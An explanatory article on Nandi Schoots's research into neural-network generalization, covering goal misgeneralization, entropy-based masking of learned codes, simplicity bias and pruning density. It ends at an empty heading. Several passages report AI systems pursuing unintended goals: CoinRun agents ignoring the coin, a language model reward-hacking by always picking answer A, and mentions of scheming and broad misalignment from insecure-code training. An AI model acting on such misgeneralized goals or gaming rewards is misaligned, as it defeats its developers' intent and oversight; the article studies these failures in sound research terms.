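# Nandi Schoots's research on how neural networks generalize and why they fail on unfamiliar data

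## Generalization, distributional shift and goal misgeneralization

Nandi Schoots is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Oxford who studies how neural networks generalize, meaning how they behave on data they were not trained on. She came to the subject from pure mathematics. Her PhD was at the STAI CDT, a doctoral programme in safe and trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial College London, where Peter McBurney and Murray Shanahan supervised her. An early student profile there, *Nandi Schoots*, describes her work on how machines might learn human values and on debates between AI systems. The STAI CDT's list *Theses* includes her thesis, *Untangling Neural Networks*, under 2025. She joined Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford on a postdoctoral fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. She was still affiliated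 with Oxford when she jointly supervised the study by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. She was also one of the main organizers of the first AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out safety research in teams. In *Nandi Schoots*, her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, she hopes to find "natural laws that make highly specific predictions and apply in many contexts". The Future of Life Institute's page *Nandi Schoots* describes her focus more practically as "utilizing the science of deep learning for model control before and during training".

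### Many solutions to one training set

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network does well on a set of examples, the training data. Developers then try it on examples they held back, the test data. Test examples from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and good results on them show only that the network performs well on more examples of the same kind. Examples from a different source are out-of-distribution, or OOD. Distributional shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives. Nearly every system in use faces some of it, because the world keeps changing after training stops. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that shift is inevitable in general settings, and that no designer can write down in advance a reward function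 that will be correct everywhere.

A network can do very well on its training data and still fail after a distributional shift. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a general explanation. Training searches a family of functions, one for each setting θ of the network's weights, for one that scores well on the training data. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well there but give different answers on later data. The training score doesn't determine which one training finds. That depends partly on chance, such as the network's random initial weights, and partly on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training process choose one solution over others that fit the training data equally well.

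Shah and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. Alice wants software that books flights as she would. The software assumes that she scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it searches for weights that reproduce her past choices. It has two bookings to go on. In the first she took a non-stop night flight at price 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight at 8. In the second she took a non-stop night flight at 8 over one-stop flights at 5 (night) and 7 (day). Her choice must score at least as high as each alternative, which gives four inequalities. Two of them coincide, leaving:

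- w(stops) ≤ 3 · w(price)
- w(stops) ≤ w(night) − w(price)
- w(stops) ≤ w(night) + w(price)

If the weight on stops is negative enough, many values of the other two weights reproduce all of Alice's bookings. Her real weights do (−1 for price, −5 for stops and −3 for night), but so do 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who prefers higher prices and night flights. Alice never had to choose between two non-stop flights in these bookings. When she does, software with the second set of weights books her the worst flight on offer.

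The data in this example were accurate but fit more than one answer. More bookings of the same kind would not have helped, but a booking for a daytime non-stop flight might have.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for one kind of failure under shift. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if it needs little tuning, compared with learning from scratch, to do the task well there. This tuning could be a better prompt or a short round of extra training. The model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

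They call the definition of capability provisional, and "a little tuning" is certainly vague. Their definition of a goal is deliberately minimal. A goal is a description that fits what the system does, and the network does not have to contain a representation of it or want anything.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when every reward in training was correct, so it also differs from goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses that term for cases where the goal a developer or user sets is an imperfect proxy for the one they had in mind.

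The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well game-playing agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level and the coin is at the far right, with obstacles and enemies in between. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a fixed reward, which is the only reward in the game.

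Langosco, Koch and colleagues used this layout in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). During training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end, so an agent that went for the coin would have earned the same reward in every level as one that simply went right. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin on the way.

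Success rates alone can hide goal misgeneralization. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, which looks like partial success, but a baseline agent picked it up in 55.50%. *CoinRun* attributes the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent mostly picked up coins because they were in its path. Shah and colleagues tested this more directly by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost exactly the same reward as before, whereas an agent steering towards the coin should have done worse.

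When Shah and colleagues scattered the training coins over just the rightmost fifth of each level, the resulting agent went for the coin wherever they put it. Even this mild variety was enough to distinguish the two goals. The fix was easy partly because they already knew which feature to vary. For a system with a broader task, many features happen to stay fixed throughout training, and nobody can list them all beforehand.

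An agent can also lose its competence, and in Langosco and colleagues' conference slides, changing the contrast of the CoinRun images is enough to cause this. Shah and colleagues show both competence and goal failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as well as before, but it kept following its partner and incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. It scored far lower than an agent that moved at random. Safety researchers single out goal failures mainly because a skilled system with the wrong goal can do real damage, whereas a broken one mostly achieves nothing.

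*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the formal term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where goals produce indistinguishable behaviour in training but not outside it, and proves that training under such ambiguity may lead to goal misgeneralization. The proof does not establish how often this happens. Neither do the experiments, since Shah and colleagues admit that they built many of their examples to show the failure.

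### Goals and traits in language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a newer case in language models. The setup is similar to CoinRun, but with multiple-choice questions. The correct answer to every training question was labelled A, so "pick the correct answer" and "pick A" earned the same reward. The model learned to choose by position, even though every training item was factually and logically sound. The shift in behaviour carried over to data the model had never trained on, which makes it more worrying than an effect limited to one question set.

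Not every trained-in trait spreads so widely. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations and then asked them questions that were less and less related to that material. The ideological shift faded as the questions became less related, but it still influenced a separate task that measured gender bias. How far a trait spreads therefore seems to depend on the model's notion of similarity between situations, which may not match a human reader's.

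### Whether low-level bias can explain high-level goals

Shah and colleagues show only that an agent could learn either to reach for the coin or to run to the wall, but they expect inductive bias to make one outcome much more likely in practice. They suggest that developers who understood this bias might be able to predict the failure, or change the bias to favour the intended goal. Other researchers doubt that the biases anyone can study today have much to do with goals.

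The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* tries to connect the two levels by counting parameters. A simple goal takes fewer weights to specify than a complicated one, leaving more weights free to take any value. In a toy network with three parameters, a goal that fixes one parameter leaves a surface of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line. A haphazard search is more likely to find the surface. The post therefore suggests that training will tend to favour the simplest goal that succeeds, and that in CoinRun "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level".

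The argument is attractive, but its coin example is weaker than it looks. Touching the coin ends the level, so the intended goal is just "reach the coin", without the extra clause that made it seem complicated. Whether a network needs more weights to locate a coin than a wall has to be tested, and can't be inferred from how the goals are worded in English. In the post's second example, a small grid game, an agent gathers apples and picks up shields against monsters. It had trained only on short episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, and in longer ones it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The post interprets this as the agent having learned the simpler rule, but Shah and colleagues, who ran the experiment, placed the agent somewhere between the simple rule and the intended one. The post includes no original experiments, and one commenter suspected that the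 order in which a network learns things matters more than how much room each solution takes up.

A reader raised a more basic objection in the discussion of *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda on which policies language models learn by default when several would achieve a similar training score. The agenda is motivated partly by preventing goal misgeneralization. The reader objected that work on inductive bias usually concerns a far lower level of abstraction than notions like scheming, meaning a model's pursuit of aims it hides from its overseers. The agenda's author agreed, and avoids the term "inductive bias" for that reason. The agenda proposes to measure the high-level tendencies directly, by training a model on something narrow and then testing it for a broad trait. But its author also thought that any account of these tendencies will have to be consistent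 with theories of generalization in simpler systems, and wanted to draw on those theories. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow, and concerns whether low-level findings can predict a model's goals or only rule out some accounts of them.

Researchers also disagree about singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible solutions. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents it as a way to understand and predict generalization, with uses in alignment. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* disputes that it explains generalization in neural networks at all.

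The thin definition of a goal, as only a description of how a system behaves, gives the hopeful view some support. Under this definition, a choice between goals is a choice between functions, which inductive bias by definition helps to make. But predicting the CoinRun result would require a quantity, computed before the coin is moved, that ranks "reach the coin" against "go right", and none of these works supplies one. It may be possible to steer generalization without such a measure. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from the finding that models which learn to write insecure code can become misaligned in unrelated ways. The technique removed chosen concepts from a model's internal workings during training, without changing the training data, and produced models that wrote insecure code but did not show the wider misalignment. It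 therefore controlled a high-level trait without relying on a general theory of inductive bias.

Schoots's own papers study generalization at a low level, through representations, weights and training data. In *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Schoots and Cope (2023) blanked out parts of a trained network's internal code and measured the effect on unfamiliar images. In her 2024 pruning work, she studied how much of a network is put to use by training, which bears on simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions or simple cues. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for reworded copies of test questions in training sets. Such copies can make a test of familiar material look like a test of generalization. A search by name found no talk, post, thesis or project description in which Schoots links her work to goal misgeneralization.

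## Removing low-entropy bits from a network's internal representation

Schoots and Cope start from the idea that a network learns to recognise common features better than rare ones. They imagine photographs from two safari trips with the same people but different trucks. A network trained to tell the trips apart should become good at recognising the trucks, because each appears in many photographs. If an unusual tree appears in only one photograph, the network may learn only the pattern of pixels the tree makes there, and could miss the same tree in a new picture.

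The truck feature splits the photographs roughly in half, while the tree feature separates one photograph from all the others. Entropy measures how even such a split is. Schoots and Cope hypothesize that a feature's entropy indicates how useful it will be after a distributional shift. If they are right, developers could find the fragile parts of a network without any of the unfamiliar data. Schoots and Cope presented the work at a workshop on domain generalization at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference.

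The safari example also exposes a gap in the argument. The trucks are easy to recognise, but they would not help on a third safari with a third truck. Entropy might indicate how reliably a network detects a feature, but not whether the feature still matters in the new setting.

### From an image to a string of bits

To make entropy easy to calculate, Schoots and Cope had a network, the encoder, compress each image into n bits. A second network, the distinguisher, receives the bits and k candidate images, made up of the original and k − 1 distractors, and has to pick out the original. This matching game needs no labels, so it can use any collection of images. A test of image classification would have needed unfamiliar images with the same or overlapping labels.

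The encoder uses convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns, to reduce a 32 × 32-pixel colour image to n numbers. A channel between the two networks then turns each number into something close to a bit. During training, the channel adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and applies a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Noise can easily change the sign of a number near zero, so training favours large positive or negative numbers, which the sigmoid maps close to 1 or 0. The output is still continuous, so gradient descent can adjust both networks together. After training, the channel drops the noise and rounds each value to 0 or 1.

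The distinguisher runs its own convolutional network over every candidate, attaches the code to each result and passes all k results to a small transformer, which scores each candidate. During training, the system also slightly rotates, shifts and zooms each image and changes its contrast. It does this independently for the encoder and the distinguisher, so their copies of the original differ, which discourages codes that merely record particular pixel values.

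The channel comes from a technique that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2016 for agents that learn to communicate. Cope and Schoots had already used it in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021), which studied a game in which a teacher sends a student a symbol for each of three observations. The teacher then sends a symbol for an observation that the student can't see, and the student has to name the observation. Agents trained only with themselves played perfectly with themselves but scored 0.39 with strangers, hardly better than guessing. They had stored one fixed code in their weights and had not learned to pick up new ones.

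Cope and Schoots fixed this by altering the channel during training. When they replaced symbols at random with a probability of 0.3 and trained the agents to follow the code taught in each episode, success with strangers rose to 0.98. Shuffling all the symbols in each episode gave 0.96. Replacing every symbol gave only 0.49, because the teachers no longer learned to make a useful code of their own. Both papers add noise to the channel to obtain discrete messages. The 2021 paper also randomises the messages to change what the agents learn, whereas the 2023 paper alters the code only after training.

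### Entropy, masking and the ideal feature

Let p be the share of images in a dataset for which a bit is 1. The bit's entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy is 1 for p = 0.5, 0.47 for p = 0.1 and 0.08 for p = 0.01. The formula is symmetric, so a bit that is on for 99% of images has the same low entropy as one that is on for 1%. The safari tree is a very extreme case. A bit that is on for 1% of the 50,000 training images is on for 500 of them, which gives a network far more to learn from than a single photograph.

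Schoots and Cope remove a bit by replacing it with 0.5. The distinguisher receives m·r + (1 − m)·½, where r is the bit and m is 1 for bits they keep and 0 for bits they mask. They rank the bits by entropy and mask a chosen share of them, taking the lowest-entropy bits, the highest-entropy bits, or a random selection. Unlike pruning, which deletes some of the network's weights, masking leaves the weights unchanged.

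An appendix asks which features would be best in an idealised version of the game. Each bit reports whether one feature is present, the features are independent, and the distinguisher picks at random among the candidates that match the code. If v candidates match, it wins with probability 1/v. Averaging over all the cases gives:

P(win) = (1/k) · Σ [1 − (1 − q)ᵏ]

The sum runs over the possible codes, and q is the share of images with a given code. Each bracket is the probability that at least one of the k candidates has that code. P(win) is therefore the expected number of different codes among the candidates, divided by k. The best features are the ones that maximize this expected number.

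With two bits and k = 3, all four codes have q = 0.25 if each feature is present in half the images. Each bracket is then 1 − 0.75³ = 0.578, and the chance of winning is 4 × 0.578 / 3, or 77%. If each feature is present in a tenth of the images, the four values of q are 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The brackets then add up to 1.516, and the chance of winning falls to 51%, compared with 33% for guessing.

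Schoots and Cope show that the derivative of P(win) with respect to each frequency is zero at 0.5, and conclude that 0.5 is optimal. Their argument omits a step, because a derivative can also be zero at a minimum. Every term (1 − q)ᵏ curves upward as a function of any one frequency, and P(win) subtracts these terms, so P(win) curves downward. A frequency of 0.5 is therefore best for each feature, whatever the frequencies of the others.

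This advantage shrinks as codes get longer. With 64 independent features, each present in a tenth of the images, two random images would share a code about three times in a million, so even very lopsided features would nearly always distinguish two images. The trained networks roughly fit this pattern. In codes of 8, 16 or 32 bits, every bit had an entropy above 0.8, so there were no low-entropy bits to compare with the others. Codes of 64 bits or more had a wide range of entropies, so Schoots and Cope studied lengths of 64, 128, 256 and 512.

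### What happened when they masked the bits

They trained 54 models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with k set to 3, 5, 10 or 20. Three models failed to converge, leaving 51. Depending on the code length, average accuracy was 87% to 91% at k = 3 but 48% to 66% at k = 20, where individual runs differed greatly.

They then tested the models on five other datasets. Accuracy did not fall on CIFAR-100 or Stanford Online Products, so they left both out of the analysis of shift. It fell on Plant Village (photographs of leaves), more on Colorectal Histology (microscope images of tissue) and most on MNIST (handwritten digits). They masked between 15% and 50% of the bits, but restricted the main analysis to 25% or less after seeing that larger masks nearly always did harm. The table gives the mean change in accuracy in percentage points, with the standard deviation.

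| Bits masked | CIFAR-10 | Plant Village | Colorectal Histology | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | +1.6 ± 8.0 | +3.0 ± 23.7 | −2.0 ± 14.3 | +9.4 ± 15.6 |
| Highest entropy | −4.3 ± 21.4 | −18.5 ± 21.8 | −7.8 ± 19.0 | −16.6 ± 5.3 |
| Random | +2.5 ± 12.3 | +2.1 ± 19.6 | +3.4 ± 10.9 | +4.2 ± 13.7 |

Removing the highest-entropy bits hurt performance most on every dataset. Schoots and Cope did not find this surprising, since these bits carry the most information. The 9.4-point gain on MNIST from removing low-entropy bits is more striking, because the distinguisher did better with less information.

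Much of the spread comes from mixing easy and hard versions of the game. The next table groups the models by the k they trained with, with about 25% of the bits masked. Each cell gives the change from low-entropy masking, then the change from random masking.

| k | Plant Village | Colorectal Histology | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +8.1 / +6.2 | +2.8 / +5.8 | +16.6 / +6.5 |
| 5 | +13.8 / +9.8 | +0.7 / +5.1 | +22.2 / +9.5 |
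| 10 | −3.0 / −3.1 | −4.0 / +3.9 | −3.3 / −1.1 |
| 20 | −2.4 / −0.8 | −7.3 / −2.6 | +0.7 / −0.6 |

Low-entropy masking helps only the models trained with two or four distractors. With 10 or 20 distractors, it produces no clear gain on any of the three datasets.

### Effective robustness

A model may do better on unfamiliar data simply because it is more accurate overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues illustrate this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) with two models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model does slightly better on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

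Their remedy is to fit a baseline β to models that have had no special treatment, which predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its standard accuracy. *Effective robustness* is the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

A treatment can raise effective robustness, ρ, and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both the original and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also define *relative robustness*, the treated model's accuracy on shifted data minus that of the same model untreated, and want a treatment to improve both kinds of robustness. In one of their tests on video frames, models trained to resist adversarial images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

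By these definitions, the changes in the tables above for the three unfamiliar datasets measure relative robustness. Schoots and Cope also plotted effective robustness for the models with k = 3 and k = 5. Low-entropy and random masking both moved the models closer to the line where accuracy on shifted data equals accuracy on standard data, while top-entropy masking moved them further away. On Plant Village, the masked models recovered nearly all of their CIFAR-10 accuracy. Low-entropy masking outperformed random masking by the largest margin on MNIST.

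Equal accuracy is a questionable target here. Taori and colleagues chose natural shifts for which people had checked the images, so an ideal classifier should lose little or no accuracy, but the matching game has no such guarantee. Two handwritten sevens look much more alike than two typical photographs, and may be harder to tell apart even for a system trained on digits. Some of the drop in accuracy on MNIST may therefore be due to the task being harder, and the tests don't show how much.

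### Does low entropy cause the harm?

The paper's title states that low-entropy variables hurt out-of-distribution performance. Removing random bits also improves accuracy, so removing low-entropy bits has to improve it more to support that claim. On MNIST, low-entropy masking beats random masking by 10 points at k = 3 and 13 points at k = 5, more than the standard deviation of either result. On Plant Village its advantage is two to four points, well within the spread. Random masking does better on Colorectal Histology at every k and slightly better on CIFAR-10 overall. The title therefore generalises from one dataset and the easier versions of one task.

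Schoots and Cope report that paired t-tests found every change in the first table significant at the 5% level. This is hard to reconcile with the standard deviations if each of the 51 models counts once. Random masking on Plant Village has a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 19.6, which would give a t-value of about 0.8, well below the 2 or so needed for significance. With that mean and standard deviation, a significant result would take more than 300 independent measurements. The tests may have counted each model several times, for instance at different masking shares, but repeated measurements of one model are not independent. With one measurement per model, only the gain on MNIST would still be significant among the effects of low-entropy masking on the four datasets.

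The value 0.5 is also not equally neutral for every bit. It is the average for a bit that is on half the time, but for a bit that is almost always 0, it is far from anything the channel normally sends after training. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) warns that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes would probably do drastic harm. In that study's CIFAR-10 networks, however, setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers the average, or a value from another input, because these remove only the information that varies between inputs and keep the network closer to its usual state. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also treats zero as arbitrary, and reruns its main experiments with averages as a check.

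Schoots and Cope replaced masked bits only with 0.5. This probably puts low-entropy masking at a disadvantage, which doesn't readily explain its gain on MNIST but could explain why it did worse than random masking elsewhere. Repeating the experiment with each bit's training average as the replacement would help settle this. It would also help to specify which data determine the entropy ranking. The hypothesis concerns entropy on the training distribution, and the paper plots entropies measured on CIFAR-10, but its masking rule refers only to "a given dataset".

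Schoots and Cope could not explain why masking improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself, where they expected the encoder to have already learned the best code. They first suspected that masking undid overfitting, but ruled this out because accuracy was about the same on training and test images. At k = 5, even masking the highest-entropy bits raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by an average of 2.7 points, though with a spread of 6.3. One untested possibility is that the distinguisher, which trained on blurred values, relies too heavily on the hard 0s and 1s it receives afterwards, so a few values of 0.5 help whichever bits they replace. However, Schoots and Cope state that rounding the bits does not reduce performance, which counts against this explanation.

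They also don't know why the effect fades at higher k. The cause could be something fundamental about harder tasks, or just the poorer quality of those models. They wanted to know, too, whether other systems built on the same codes would also be robust. A search by title found no replication that resolves any of these questions.

### Other evidence on which features survive a shift

Some later work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into many separate features, fits the intuition about rare features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares autoencoders trained from different random starting points and finds that the features that fail to reappear are concentrated among the rarely active ones. Features that depend on the starting point may be less trustworthy, but the study did not test whether they fail on unfamiliar data.

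Depth in the network is another possible guide, and the evidence for it is stronger. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze the weights of trained image classifiers and attached a linear classifier to each layer, which they trained only on the original data. On the group of images where a model does worst, accuracy rose from 56.0% at the last hidden layer to 82.0% at the best earlier layer for CelebA, a set of faces, and from 79.4% to 87.1% for Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. Some vision transformers gained much less, with results changing by −0.2 to +1.3 points when the added classifiers had plenty of shifted data to train on.

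To find out why, Uselis and Oh measured how far test images were from training images of the same group in each layer's representation, and compared this with the distances among the training images. For under-represented groups, the test images were further away in the last hidden layer than in earlier layers. They suggest that the last hidden layer has become too specialised to the training distribution. Their method needs some shifted examples to choose the best layer, whereas an entropy-based method would not if the hypothesis held. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) also seeks a measure that does not need shifted examples. It tests whether the geometry of a network's representations on familiar data tracks its accuracy on unfamiliar data.

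Features that hardly vary in training can also be valuable. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides. Since every training image is a tissue slide, that fact has zero entropy and doesn't help tell the classes apart. They proved that, under ideal compression, a classifier discards such information completely. It then struggles to notice when an image is of the wrong kind.

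In Yang and colleagues' experiments on colon tissue, a standard detector set to a 95% true-positive rate had a false-positive rate of 53.0% on unfamiliar images from other domains, compared with 0.0% for a detector using features from a network pretrained on diverse images. They caution that they did not measure the lost information directly, and that a detector can also fail by making poor use of information the network still has.

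The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. A bit that is almost always 0 on photographs and often 1 on handwritten digits could mislead a distinguisher trained on few examples where it was 1. The same bit would be a good sign that the input is no longer a photograph, so deleting it might improve the match but make the change in input harder to detect.

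## How much of a network training puts to use

Masking changed the code a network produced but not its weights. In her 2024 pruning work, Schoots asked how many of its weights a trained network needs. The question is related to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions and cues. Many researchers think this bias explains how well networks do on new data, but it can also explain some of their failures when the data distribution shifts.

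### Why random weights tend to give simple functions

Networks often have far more weights than training examples, and could fit the examples in many ways that fail on new data. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, suggest why networks usually generalize anyway. Many settings of the weights produce the same function. If most settings produce simple functions, a search through the settings will usually end at a simple function.

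They tested this on a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and a single output of 0 or 1. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. The frequencies closely followed a law that gives the r-th most common function a probability of 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1 in 89 for the most common one. If all functions were equally likely, hardly any would have come up twice. The frequent functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could describe their outputs briefly.

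Valle Pérez and colleagues conclude that this bias is the fundamental reason why networks generalize. That requires real tasks to have simple solutions, and their network did generalize poorly when the function it had to learn was complex. It also requires training to choose among the settings that fit the data more or less at random. Under these assumptions, they bound the expected error ε on new data, with confidence 1 − δ, after m training examples:

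−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

P(U) is the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training examples. The bound is useful only if P(U) is not too small, so the network's built-in bias has to suit the task. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which weakening this bias made generalization worse.

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to explanations of this type. Classical learning theory proves that if a learner chooses from a simple class of functions, its training error is a good guide to its error on new data. They argue that no such theorem covers the simplicity of an individual function, so appealing to simplicity relies on an unstated assumption that still needs a defence. Both the classical theorem and the bound above assume that new data come from the same source as the training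 data, so neither covers distributional shift.

### When simple cues fail

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a cue simpler when a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that cue alone. They made images by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a 0 and a car in one class and a 1 and a truck in the other. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, but shuffling the photographs did not change it. The photographs were quite informative, since one of the networks reached 95.4% when trained on them alone.

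The bias can lower accuracy even without a shift in the data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data with one simple cue that was right 95% of the time and many complex cues that were always right. The networks used only the simple cue and stayed at about 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed the simple cue, the networks learned the complex ones perfectly.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace much of the bias to the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The researchers let an algorithm design a new activation function for each task. For image classification, it found almost nothing better than ReLU. The new functions helped a lot when networks had to predict the same image labels as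 numbers, and when they worked on tabular data or modular arithmetic. In images that combined digits with photographs, a new activation function made networks rely more on the photographs, although with enough training they still came to rely mainly on simple cues. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that the role of the bias differs even between types of image task.

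The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the rule p with the lowest total cost:

cost = L(p) + N · D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example needed to make up for the rule's imperfect predictions. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per example, while a rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1. The colour rule needs fewer bits in total below 2,500 examples, and the shape rule needs fewer above that. More data can therefore stop a network from relying on a misleading shortcut. But it can also lead the network to learn a complicated cue that predicts the training labels very well but holds only in the training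 environments.

Marty and colleagues observed both effects in networks trained on coloured digits with small watermarks, and the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. But they estimated L(p) from how quickly networks learn each cue by itself, so the theory does not predict which cue will be simple for a network without such measurements.

### A simple function can have a large implementation

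These studies are about functions, whereas pruning is about an implementation, meaning the particular weights that compute a function. A network could pass on a number through one unit, or through a thousand units that each carry a thousandth of it, and the function would be equally simple either way.

*Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (Villani and Schoots, 2023) proves that every deep ReLU network computes the same function as some network with three hidden layers. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula within each. In the shallow version, the first layer checks the input against every boundary, and the second has one unit per region that is zero only if the input lies inside it. The third layer computes all the formulas and subtracts infinity from all but the right one. Networks with different architectures can turn into the same shallow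 network if they compute the same function. The conversion needs infinite weights and at least one unit per region, and the time needed to find the regions grows exponentially with the number of units. Finding them took roughly 100 seconds for networks with 11 units in their first two layers. The theorem shows how different two implementations of one function can be, but it does not establish which one training will find.

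### Effective density

In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024), Schoots, Jackson and colleagues ask whether trained networks follow something like Parkinson's law, which says that work expands to fill the time available. A wide network contains every narrower one with the same number of layers, so it could solve a task with the same few weights and ignore the rest. Their null hypothesis is that it does, so the number of weights a network needs for a task does not depend on its width.

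After training a network, they removed the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, measured accuracy on validation data, and repeated this until no weights were left. They did not retrain the network between removals, because they wanted to measure the size of the solution it had learned, not the smallest one it could learn. The effective density is the share of weights left when accuracy first drops by more than 5%. They call these remaining weights the core.

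They used three architectures:

- a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on MNIST, the handwritten digits;
- a network with two convolutional layers of 64 filters and two dense layers of 256 units, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs with either of two other optimizers, Adam and Adagrad;
- a small residual network (ResNet), whose layers have shortcuts around them, with 16 filters per layer, trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD.

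They trained each at 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 times these widths, and the fully connected network also at 5 times. They used ten random seeds for the initial weights and five for splitting the data into training and validation sets. They also compared two standard schemes for choosing the initial weights, Glorot and He, on every network except the ResNet.

The table compares the observed average densities with those the null hypothesis predicts from the core at default width. Each core size is the number of weights multiplied by the observed density.

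| Network | Width | Weights | Predicted density | Observed density | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.1× | 23,920 | 100% | 70.6% | 17,000 |
| | 0.5× | 125,600 | 91.0% | 50.7% | 64,000 |
| | 1× | 266,200 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 115,000 |
| | 2× | 592,400 | 19.5% | 39.0% | 231,000 |
| | 5× | 1,931,000 | 6.0% | 32.2% | 622,000 |
| ResNet | 0.1× | 27,762 | 100% | 55.0% | 15,000 |
| | 0.5× | 221,586 | 98.6% | 53.1% | 118,000 |
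| | 1× | 443,122 | 53.1% | 53.1% | 235,000 |
| | 2× | 886,194 | 26.4% | 54.4% | 482,000 |

The null hypothesis clearly fails. From default width to five times that width, the fully connected network grows by a factor of about 7.3 and its core by a factor of about 5.4, from roughly 115,000 to 622,000 weights. The core of the widest network is larger than the whole network at double width. At double width, the convolutional networks also kept more weights than predicted, with 36.4% kept under Adam against a predicted 11.0%, and 29.5% under Adagrad against a predicted 7.5%.

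Schoots and colleagues describe the share of weights that can be pruned as "largely invariant to model size". This description fits the ResNet much better than the fully connected network, whose density falls by more than half from the narrowest version to the widest. The fully connected network's core grows with the size of the network, but more slowly.

The ResNet figures need checking, however. The mean (53.1%) and standard deviation (4.4 points) are identical at half and default width. The number of weights also only doubles when the width doubles. A convolutional layer has a set of weights for every pair of input and output filters, so doubling the width of every layer should roughly quadruple the total, as it does in the other convolutional network.

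### Three possible explanations

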